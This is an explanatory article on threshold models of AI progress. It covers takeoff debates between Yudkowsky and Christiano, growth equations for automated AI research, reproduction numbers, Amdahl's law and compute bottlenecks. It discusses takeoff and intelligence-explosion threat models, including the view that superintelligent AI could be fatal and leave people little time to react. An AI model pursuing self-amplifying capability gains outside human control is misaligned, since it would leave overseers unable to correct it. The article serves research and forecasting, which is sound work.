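# Threshold models of AI progress: smooth change before an abrupt shift

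## What is a threshold model of AI progress?

In a threshold model of AI progress, some underlying quantity changes smoothly, but its effects change abruptly once it passes a critical value. Since the 1960s, people have disagreed about whether AI will develop this way. Some expect gradual progress up to some point, such as the full automation of AI research, and an entirely different pace after it, while others expect no such break. Both sides use the word "takeoff" for the transition from AI with modest influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. If a threshold lies ahead, an uneventful record so far is weak evidence about the next few years, and anyone who waits for visible trouble before acting may have little time left.

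A threshold model has a control variable that changes smoothly, a critical value of that variable, and an outcome that behaves differently above and below that value. People often talk about AI without specifying the variable or its critical value. They say that everything will change "once we have AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI with abilities as broad as a person's) without saying what would trigger the change. Toner (2026) asks anyone who predicts such a phase change to name the milestone and explain why it would matter.

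The standard illustration is a nuclear chain reaction. A neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of those split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces this way. A pile that starts with 1,000 neutrons has 1,000 × kⁿ after n generations. If k is 0.99, about 370 remain after a hundred generations and practically none after a thousand. If k is 1.01, there are about 2,700 after a hundred generations and 21 million after a thousand. The physics of a single neutron is the same in both piles. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this example because a little more of the same uranium moves k from just below one to just above it, and a reaction that would have died out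 grows exponentially instead.

The break at k = 1 is sharp only in the long run, though. After ten generations the two piles hold about 904 and 1,105 neutrons, which is still only a difference of degree. The gap takes many generations to grow large, so how abrupt the change looks in real time depends on how long each generation lasts.

The first man-made critical reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, shows both effects, as Yudkowsky (2013) recounts in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Enrico Fermi had calculated that his pile of uranium and graphite bricks would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th in place, his team withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod in stages. At each stage the neutron level rose and then flattened. (Below the critical point, each stray neutron starts a chain with a finite average total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100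 when k is 0.99.) Before the last pull, Fermi announced that this time the level would keep climbing. It did, with k at 1.0006, doubling every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later. The doubling was that slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge with a delay, and the pile needed them to keep k above one. If prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

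The uranium pile shows that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect without anything mysterious in between. It isn't evidence about AI, and Yudkowsky adds that he doesn't intend it as an argument by analogy.

### Speed, continuity and predictability

Writers on takeoff often run together whether progress is fast, whether it is continuous and whether anyone can predict it.

Speed is measured in calendar time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions, which the research group AI Impacts reproduces, are based on duration alone: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Continuity depends on whether a stated measure, or its rate of growth, jumps. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses the history of world output to show the difference. Output over 10,000 years fits a single accelerating trend, so its growth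 is continuous in that sense, but the Industrial Revolution still seems abrupt on a scale of millennia.

Many people confusingly say "slow takeoff" when they mean a smooth one. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff could well finish at an earlier date than an abrupt one. If middling AI already speeds up research, strong AI arrives sooner than it would if middling AI were useless.

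Predictability depends on how well people understand the mechanism. Fermi's result was abrupt, but he predicted the layer at which it would happen. Someone who had only extrapolated the graph of neutron levels would have been badly wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers are in the second position, because nobody knows where the thresholds are or how close current systems are to them. They accept that progress can look incremental. METR, an organisation that tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, has found a roughly exponential curve, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that its smoothness should reassure anyone.

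In a threshold model, one quantity can change smoothly while another that depends on it changes abruptly. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a numerical example. Suppose an AI's effective IQ triples every year, but people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some improvement on a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed, though the rate of progress is the same. The claim that AI progress is continuous is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a measure, and a measure that researchers can plot may not be the one whose changes the rest of the world notices.

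### Two candidate thresholds

The older candidate is the feedback threshold, the point at which AI contributes enough to AI research for progress to accelerate by itself. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

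The conclusion does not follow as it stands, because a machine may be able to improve its successor only a little, and the successor its own successor less, until the series stalls. An explosion requires each gain in ability to produce a large enough further gain, a premise that later writers have argued about. Yudkowsky borrows the letter k for the ratio of each further gain to the one before it. If k is below one, he expects a "fizzle". For instance, if an amount of work w yields a gain of only log(w), then 1,000 units of work yield about 6.91, and reinvesting that gain raises the figure by only 0.1 per cent. If k is slightly above one, he expects steady compounding, much like the world economy's. If k is far above one, and the AI can reinvest its gains at once by rewriting its software or acquiring more hardware, he expects Good's explosion.

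The control variable here is AI's contribution to AI research, for which the automated share of the work is a rough proxy. The critical value is the point beyond which progress would speed up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs were held fixed. Progress can be very quick below the threshold because companies keep adding researchers and chips, but it would not keep accelerating if they stopped.

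Good's argument also gives little indication of where the threshold lies or how sharply the pace changes there. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that a machine better than all humans at everything would be enough for very rapid progress. The pace must rise somewhere between the present level and that one, but it could rise steadily the whole way. To predict an abrupt shift, one must also claim that systems slightly below some level gain almost nothing from improving themselves, while systems slightly above it gain a great deal.

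The other candidate is a generality threshold, which does not require a loop. On this view, separate abilities at some point combine into general ability, and usefulness then rises abruptly. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 of a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added", and he based the suggestion on the gap between chimpanzees and humans. He and Soares still think such a threshold is likely, but they do not claim to know what the gear is. It might be long-term memory, the ability to keep learning after training, or a mixture of factors that must each be good enough before the combination works.

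The mixture version is the easiest to illustrate. Suppose a job has twenty steps, all of which must go right. A system that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes the job about 12 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes it about 82 per cent of the time. Reliability on each step hasn't jumped, but an employer would have no use for the first system and might well use the second. This example falls some way short of what Yudkowsky has in mind, because it produces a steep rise rather than a break and involves one job, while he is talking about very many at once.

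The generality threshold is less developed as a model than the feedback-loop threshold. Researchers can at least try to estimate how much of AI research is automated and how that affects the pace of progress. But there is no agreed measure of how close a system is to general ability, so the generality model lacks a control variable and therefore a critical value. This makes the idea hard to test, though it could still be true. The two thresholds could also be crossed at the same time, because a system that suddenly acquired general ability could then do the parts of AI research that had held the loop back.

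Yudkowsky and Soares say their case that superintelligent AI would be fatal holds even if AI improves steadily past human level, without crossing a threshold. Thresholds matter to them because crossing one would leave people less time to react.

### Gradual accounts

The AI researcher Paul Christiano set out the best-known gradual account in 2018. He argued that someone will build very powerful AI before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, because a worse version of a thing is usually easier to make. He expected the weaker AI to have nearly as large an effect, so it will have transformed the world before the stronger AI arrives. The same reasoning applies to the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. AI that is mediocre at this will come before AI that is excellent at it, and progress will speed up along the way.

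Christiano made this testable by predicting that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles (and, similarly, that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one). World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. Christiano therefore expects some years of growth well above today's rate but well below 100 per cent. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

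A takeoff that passes the test may not feel gradual to the people living through it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case where AI substitutes perfectly for human workers and AI output triples every year. The figures below assume human output stays fixed at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.5% |
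| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output first doubles within a single year between years 4 and 5. It very nearly doubles over the four years before that, and any ordinary growth in human output would complete that doubling, so this counts as slow by Christiano's test. Yet growth in year 1 would have seemed normal, and four years later the economy is doubling annually.

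Yudkowsky still rejects the account. In *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021), a written exchange with Christiano, he accepts that there is always a precursor, such as the almost critical pile in Chicago an hour before the critical one. But he denies that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology must have even 10 per cent of the effect. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower, and no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas did a tenth of its business a year earlier. Christiano answers that developers will be trying to make AI useful at every stage, and that things people deliberately optimise tend to improve smoothly. The example of the nuclear pile cannot settle their disagreement, which is about whether usefulness tracks technical progress when many people are trying to increase usefulness directly.

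The test distinguishes the two men's views, but it can provide early evidence only against Yudkowsky's. A four-year doubling that came before a one-year doubling would count heavily against his view. Ordinary growth counts against neither view until a one-year doubling, or something worse, happens.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give a quite different gradual account in *AI as Normal Technology*. Christiano expects explosive growth that starts without a sudden break, whereas they expect the economic and social effects of AI to take decades. They separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of products and from adoption by firms and the public, and argue that the speed of each stage is limited. Electricity and computing took decades to spread because firms had to reorganise around them, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason why AI should be different.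 They use "normal" to compare AI with such technologies, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they insist that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

*AGI is not a milestone* (2025) argues against the threshold idea. It says that the nuclear bomb was a real milestone because nobody could doubt that it had gone off and its effects were immediate, and that AGI would have neither property. It also argues that no particular level of capability stands out as the one that counts, and that capability is not the same as power, which depends on what people allow a system to do. This is a strong argument against sudden effects across the whole economy, but a weaker one against the feedback threshold, because a laboratory can use its own AI for its own research without waiting for hospitals and law firms to reorganise.

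Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI research could speed up without limit, given the cost of computing and the need for real-world data, but they conceded that they might be wrong and that some discontinuities in impact could follow. They have since given this possibility more weight. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) holds that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through AI that improves itself, though he still denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. By November 2026, measuring progress towards such self-improvement was the first item on the research agenda in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026).

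The normal-technology view and Yudkowsky's both predict slow AI adoption and unremarkable growth figures for now. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Yudkowsky expects regulation and institutional inertia to keep AI out of most of the economy, and he expects world output to stay on trend for as long as they do. But he thinks AI will eventually be able to get around those obstacles, while Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent this.

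## Why can a feedback loop in AI research look ordinary until it passes its critical point?

AI research speeds up by itself if each improvement in AI raises research capacity by more than it raises the difficulty of finding the next improvement. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers, who write two papers a month. The next doubling needs more papers, because the easy ideas are gone. It takes less time than the first only if it needs fewer than four papers.

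| Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Progress fizzles |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Progress accelerates |

Ideas get harder to find in every row. The critical case is when each doubling needs twice as many papers as the last, because the number of researchers also doubles. In the bottom row, the time between doublings shrinks so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so the toy model must stop applying before then.

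The rows are identical for the first two months, and cases closer to the critical one stay similar for much longer. If each doubling needs 1.9 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes 1.9 months, compared with 2.1 months if it needs 2.1 times as many. The first case ends in an explosion and the second in a fizzle, but they reach their second doubling only six days apart.

### The growth equation

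The standard model adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is effective research labour, the number of researchers adjusted for their productivity. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the speed, and if λ is lower, some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, E^λ / A^β, which rises with more labour and falls as past progress accumulates.

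As long as people do the research, E grows mainly because laboratories hire. The growth rate of A then settles where the two effects balance, at r times the growth rate of labour, with r = λ/β. If research labour grows by 50 per cent a year, software quality ends up growing by about 38 per cent a year when r is 0.8 and about 76 per cent when r is 1.4. Both are straight lines on a logarithmic graph. Someone who can measure both labour and software can work out r from the two growth rates, but can't tell from the shape of the software curve that r = 1 matters.

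Once AI does all the research, r determines whether progress accelerates or dies away, whereas before it affected only the slope of a straight line. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E becomes proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and every improvement raises the growth rate. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls.

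The weak point of this derivation is that A treats efficiency gains and capability gains as interchangeable. Efficiency gains let a laboratory run more AI researchers, while capability gains make each one better. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Chan and colleagues concede that no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace a genius, and they infer that capability gains could strengthen the loop more than the equation predicts. By the same reasoning, efficiency gains alone would strengthen it less than predicted.

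### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in an example, averages of estimates from three areas of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software progress takes to halve the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability.

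| Doubling | Length in months | Months elapsed at its end | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 1.7 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 times |

The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings, or 17 months. Progress that would have taken a year at the starting rate then takes about five weeks. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) calculates from the same figures that A would become infinite after 19.0 months if the pattern continued. The growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before that point, so it only doubles in the first nine and a half months, and most of the acceleration comes in the last few months.

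r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. A λ of 1.40 is surprising because it means that doubling the number of researchers raises the speed of progress 2.6-fold, whereas λ is assumed to be at most 1 in Jones's theory. If λ is 1 and β is low enough to keep r the same, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17. The example also leaves out shortages of computing power and data, and it keeps r constant, although Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually as software approaches physical limits.

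It also starts from today's pace, which may be too slow. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer has enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as current systems. Leading companies now employ thousands. Eth and Davidson guess that the extra labour could cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two, a speed-up that would not depend on r.

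A large speed-up after automation would therefore not show that the loop had passed its critical point. Eth and Davidson describe a case in which r is only 0.7. Software takes one month to double the first time, and the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows from the beginning, but software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They thought this was roughly comparable to the yearly improvement in leading systems from all sources in 2025.

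### Acceleration without full automation

Acceleration doesn't require full automation, although full automation makes the algebra easy. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a more general condition that also covers laboratories where people and AI work together. They state it in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another, with everything else fixed. If 1 per cent more fertiliser raises a harvest by 0.3 per cent, the elasticity of the harvest with respect to fertiliser is 0.3.

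The elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A measures how strongly the speed of improvement responds to the level already reached. Existing algorithms affect that speed directly, by making new ones easier or harder to find, and indirectly, by making AI more capable and so able to contribute more to research. The elasticity along each of these paths is the product of the elasticities of its links, and the total elasticity is the sum across all paths. If the total is above 1, a 1 per cent rise in A raises dA/dt by more than 1 per cent, so the growth rate, (dA/dt)/A, goes up. When this happens with all outside inputs fixed, Cunningham and colleagues call it self-sustaining acceleration.

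The growth equation is a special case. With Chan and colleagues' figures, the direct path has an elasticity of 1 − β, or −0.01. Under full automation, the path through research labour has an elasticity of 1.40, which brings the total to 1.39. If people still do some of the work, a 1 per cent improvement in software raises effective research labour by only s per cent. The path through labour then has an elasticity of 1.40 × s, and the total exceeds the critical value of 1 when s exceeds 0.72. In general, s has to exceed 1/r. If r is 1.39, the loop can pass its critical point while people still do some of the work. If r is 0.9, even fully automated research, where s is 1, would slow down.

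The number s is distinct from the share of research tasks that AI performs. Their relation depends on how much the remaining tasks delay the others. For example, an AI that writes all the code may add little if everyone is waiting for experiments to finish.

The condition can also hold for a while and then fail. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up, where AI can improve only one of them. If each process initially uses 50 units of compute, halving the amount one uses lowers the total from 100 to 75, a second halving lowers it to 62.5, and no number of halvings brings it below 50. The elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to the improved process shrinks towards zero, and the acceleration ends, a pattern they call a growth spurt. Something similar happens when a component has little room to improve. Code that already uses half of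 a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

For the present, their rough calibration puts the total below 1, though rising.

### The reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the same threshold with a reproduction number R, which plays the part that the multiplication factor plays for neutrons. He defines it as

R = χa/σ

where a is the amount by which a unit gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next system, and σ is the rate at which each unit of progress makes further progress harder. An AI that proposes excellent ideas has a high a, but χ will be low if the laboratory can test few of them. Translated into the growth equation, with ability measured as the logarithm of A, R is simply r × s. The condition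 R > 1 is therefore the one that Cunningham and colleagues reach through elasticities.

Burtsev also works out how long the crossing takes to show. Imagine that a laboratory makes a small lucky improvement, which puts it slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The laboratory now faces harder problems, and this erodes the lead at a rate vσ, where v is the current speed of progress. Its AI is also better at research, which adds to the lead, but only after a delay τ, the time an improvement needs to return as higher research productivity. Near the critical point the lead grows at a yearly rate of about

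vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

Suppose the delay is half a year and vσ = 1 per year, so without feedback a year's progress would make research 2.7 times harder. If R is 1.1, the lead grows at a rate of 0.1 divided by 1.55, or about 6.5 per cent a year, and takes about 11 years to double.

The growth rate given by the formula passes smoothly through zero as R passes 1, so nothing jumps at the critical point, just as in the uranium pile. The difference between an R just below 1 and one just above it may take decades to show. More staff and chips raise v, but however large v becomes, the lead cannot grow faster than ln(R)/τ, because each improvement must go through the development cycle before it can contribute to the next. With a half-year delay, the lead takes at least 3.6 years to double if R = 1.1, compared with half a year if R = 2. A change that people would call abrupt needs an R well above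 1 or a very short cycle.

A system can therefore be self-amplifying while progress is slow. Progress can also be fast in a system that isn't self-amplifying, because v appears in the rate at which the lead grows but not in R. For example, a laboratory that triples its staff and computing power will probably progress faster, but each improvement may still lead to less than one equally valuable further improvement.

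Burtsev's simulations show both gradual and abrupt progress, with parameters that he chose to display different kinds of behaviour and did not fit to data. Without feedback, his simulated AI reaches general ability after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. With feedback too weak to bring R to 1, it takes 21 and 74 years. In a "weak supercritical" run, R starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 and drops below 1 again well before the AI reaches general ability. That run takes 13 years to reach general ability and 25 to reach superintelligence, with no obvious takeoff when R crosses 1. In the fastest run, R is already 3.75 on the first day, and superintelligence follows general ability by less than six months. The runs therefore show that strong feedback can produce abrupt change, but none of them shows a system that starts below the critical point, crosses it and then takes off abruptly. For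 that, R would have to rise quickly from below 1 to far above it.

A crossing may also be invisible from inside any one organisation. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published work and tools, their joint R is 1.1. Improvements then amplify as they pass between them, even though each laboratory would correctly measure its own internal loop as subcritical.

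### The time around the loop

When r is above 1, the growth equation under full automation sends A to infinity on a definite date. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the equation fails before then, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware has a maximum speed. In a well-known earlier case from 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues, who cite this case, wrote a month before that date that the population was still finite.

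Ord (2026) makes the more basic objection in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that improvements in the equation feed back instantly, whereas a real laboratory has to build, train and test a system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. If it never falls below some positive minimum, only a finite number of trips fit in before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at that date, however large the gains per trip.

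A vertical asymptote requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the first trip around the loop takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many trips fit into two years, so even a fixed gain per trip produces an asymptote. If the trips take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit and there is no asymptote. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the instructions and tools around itself, take seconds, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

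(Ord also uses the letter r, but for the whole exponent of A once research is automated, which is 1 + λ − β. With Chan and colleagues' figures both versions come to about 1.39, but only because β happens to be close to 1. If λ were 0.6 and β 0.3, their r would be 2 and Ord's 1.3. Each version passes 1 when λ passes β.)

Growth without an asymptote can still be extremely fast. Li and colleagues find that adding a fixed delay to the feedback prevents the explosion but leaves double-exponential growth, in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially. In the long run, that logarithm grows by a factor of r in each delay period. With r at 1.39 and a half-year delay, the number of doublings so far would itself double about every 13 months.

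Ord considers a milder course plausible. In it, human researchers first produce exponential growth at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the loop, the generation time falls and growth speeds up, until the generation time reaches its minimum. If each trip around the loop still improves A by the same proportion, growth then settles into a much faster exponential, and later levels off as A nears some ceiling. The abrupt change is then a shift from one steady growth rate to another. That may still be enough to cause trouble, since a tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year without any further acceleration.

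Ord's argument refutes a literal asymptote, which hardly anyone believed in. It also weakens the last part of the 17-month example. By the ninth doubling, software doubles about every two weeks, while Chan and colleagues note that training a frontier model can take three months or more. A laboratory that kept a three-month cycle would need nearly six doublings per cycle, a more than fiftyfold improvement. It could shorten the cycle by improving existing models instead of training new ones, or by training with less compute, but nobody knows how much shorter the cycle can get. The early part of the example, with doublings of three or four months, depends much less on shortening the cycle.

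### Just before and just after the crossing

If a laboratory switches directly from human to fully automated research and r is above 1, the growth equation predicts a fairly clear but late signal. Before the switch, software doubles at regular intervals. With Chan and colleagues' figures, the growth rate six months after the switch is about 1.5 times what it was, and the third doubling takes a little over half as long as the first. If automation also multiplies the research workforce overnight, an observer sees a jump immediately, but would see the same jump if r were below 1.

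A gradual crossing is much harder to see. Suppose λ and β are the same as before, software doubles every 4.5 months, and effective research labour equals A^s × L^(1−s), where L is human labour. The critical value of s is then 0.72. With human labour fixed, the growth rate of software falls by about 5 per cent a year when s is 0.70 and rises by about 5 per cent a year when s is 0.74. But laboratories keep hiring. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at frontier companies have been growing two- to threefold a year. If L merely doubles each year, the growth rate of software rises by about 24 per cent a year just below the critical point and about 30 per cent a year just above it, so an observer sees acceleration in both cases. If hiring stopped, the growth rate would fall in the first case and keep rising in the second, but no laboratory is testing this.

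In Burtsev's model, with the same delay and research difficulty as before, a small lead shrinks to 93 per cent after a year if R is 0.9 and grows to 107 per cent if R is 1.1. To notice the difference, someone would have to separate the effect of one improvement from everything else the laboratory did that year. Burtsev therefore recommends measuring how effectively each gain in research ability produces the next, rather than relying on the slope of a benchmark.

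According to Ord, an observer first sees steady growth, then shortening doubling times, and finally steady growth at a higher rate. Growth rates that climb by equal steps, such as 10, then 20, then 30 per cent a month, never produce an asymptote, though someone who saw them in the middle stage might conclude that one was near. Ord argues that measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about future returns. He suggests that frontier laboratories should report their generation times, since an asymptote is impossible unless these keep falling towards zero.

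## Does automating the last research tasks matter more than automating the first?

In practice, laboratories automate their research piecemeal. Suppose AI makes a share f of the work k times faster, and the people it frees move to the rest. A project that used to take one year of a researcher's time now takes 1 − f years for the unchanged work and f/k years for the faster work. Research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

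1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and apply it to programs in which only some of the code can run faster. If AI is so fast that f/k is negligible, research goes twice as fast once AI does half of the work, 10 times as fast at 90 per cent and 100 times as fast at 99 per cent. Automating the first 1 per cent of the work raises the speed by only 1 per cent. Going from 98 to 99 per cent doubles it, and at 100 per cent no human work is left to limit it. This is the simplest reason for treating full automation as a critical point.

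The large gains at the end require AI that is far faster than people. If AI is only 10 times faster (k = 10), research speeds up about 5 times when 90 per cent of the work is automated, 9 times at 99 per cent and 10 times at 100 per cent, so automating the last tasks adds little. Even with instant AI, research speed would not jump abruptly before full automation, because each halving of the human share doubles the speed. If a laboratory halved that share every year, its research would double in speed every year, starting with the first.

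### When people cannot move to the remaining tasks

These figures assume that people can move to the tasks that remain. If a laboratory's projects pass through ten stages, and each of ten specialists spends a week on one stage, the laboratory finishes one project a week. AI then takes over nine of the stages and does them instantly. If the nine specialists can retrain, all ten people work on the last stage, and the laboratory finishes ten projects a week. If they can't, the tenth specialist still needs a week for each project, so output stays at one project a week until AI takes over the last stage too.

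The table gives the speed-up of research as a whole.

| Share of work AI does | People move, AI is instant | People move, AI is 10 times faster | People cannot move, AI is 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 | 1 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 | 1 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 | 10 |

People may be unable to help with the remaining work because they lack the skills for it, or because it doesn't go faster with more people. For example, ten researchers can't choose a research direction ten times as fast as one.

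The claim that full automation is the critical point therefore covers two models, which predict different data. If people can move to the remaining tasks and AI is at least ten times faster than they are, a laboratory that has automated 90 per cent of its research should already be working more than five times as fast. If it isn't, either the model is wrong or the 90 per cent measures something else, such as lines of code. If people can't move, the model predicts flat output at 90 per cent and a jump at the end, so flat output isn't evidence against the jump.

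The evidence so far does little to test either model. According to a figure cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26 per cent of research and development work at Anthropic in August 2026 with only high-level supervision. By the formula, automating that share alone could make research at most 1.35 times as fast.

### Weak links

Most real work lies between these extremes, because doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as in the ten-stage laboratory. If σ is between 0 and 1, the tasks are complements, so extra work on one helps, but no amount of it can replace the others. If σ is above 1, the tasks are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a lack of another.

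If σ is 0.2 and people cannot move between tasks, AI that works instantly speeds research up 1.8 times when it does 90 per cent of the tasks and 3.2 times when it does 99 per cent, so the curve is still nearly flat until the end. If σ is 0.5 and people still cannot move, the speed-ups are 10 and 100 times, the same as when tasks come in fixed proportions and people can move.

Economists also call complementary tasks weak links, since the weakest link limits the whole chain. Charles Jones illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 because of a faulty seal. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes another of his examples, that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic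 Future* (2026), Jones explains that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the same reasoning led Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in 2019 to emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

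Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fit a weak-links model to American data. They find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. They estimate that automation accounts for about half of past economic growth, according to Markus' Academy's summary of their talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). So a great deal of automation has already happened without a break in the trend. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their paper's projections that AI raises output by only 4 per cent by 2040 and that a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100.

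These forecasts are sceptical, but they resemble a threshold model because growth stays ordinary for decades and then takes off once few weak links remain.

They also concern the whole economy, which may have more weak links than a laboratory. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field of research depends on what share of the tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. All three could differ between cancer drug research and software design. AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, so Chan and colleagues think companies may automate it before most other work.

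### Compute as the remaining bottleneck

A laboratory with no human work left would still need chips for its experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that whether this limits progress depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour. If σ is above 1, AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and software progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find, in which case human researchers could have produced an intelligence explosion by themselves.

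Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. When labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising firm uses σ per cent more compute per employee. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

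They then considered that laboratories may need experiments close in size to their largest training runs. Research would then depend on how many such experiments a laboratory can afford, and each one gets more expensive as models grow. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without also adding large experiments.

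Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one per firm per year. They took the ratio of research compute to training compute from a single report about OpenAI in 2024 and applied it to every observation, which assumes that the number of large experiments is constant. They acknowledge that this could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The higher estimate dropped to 0.89, below the critical value, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

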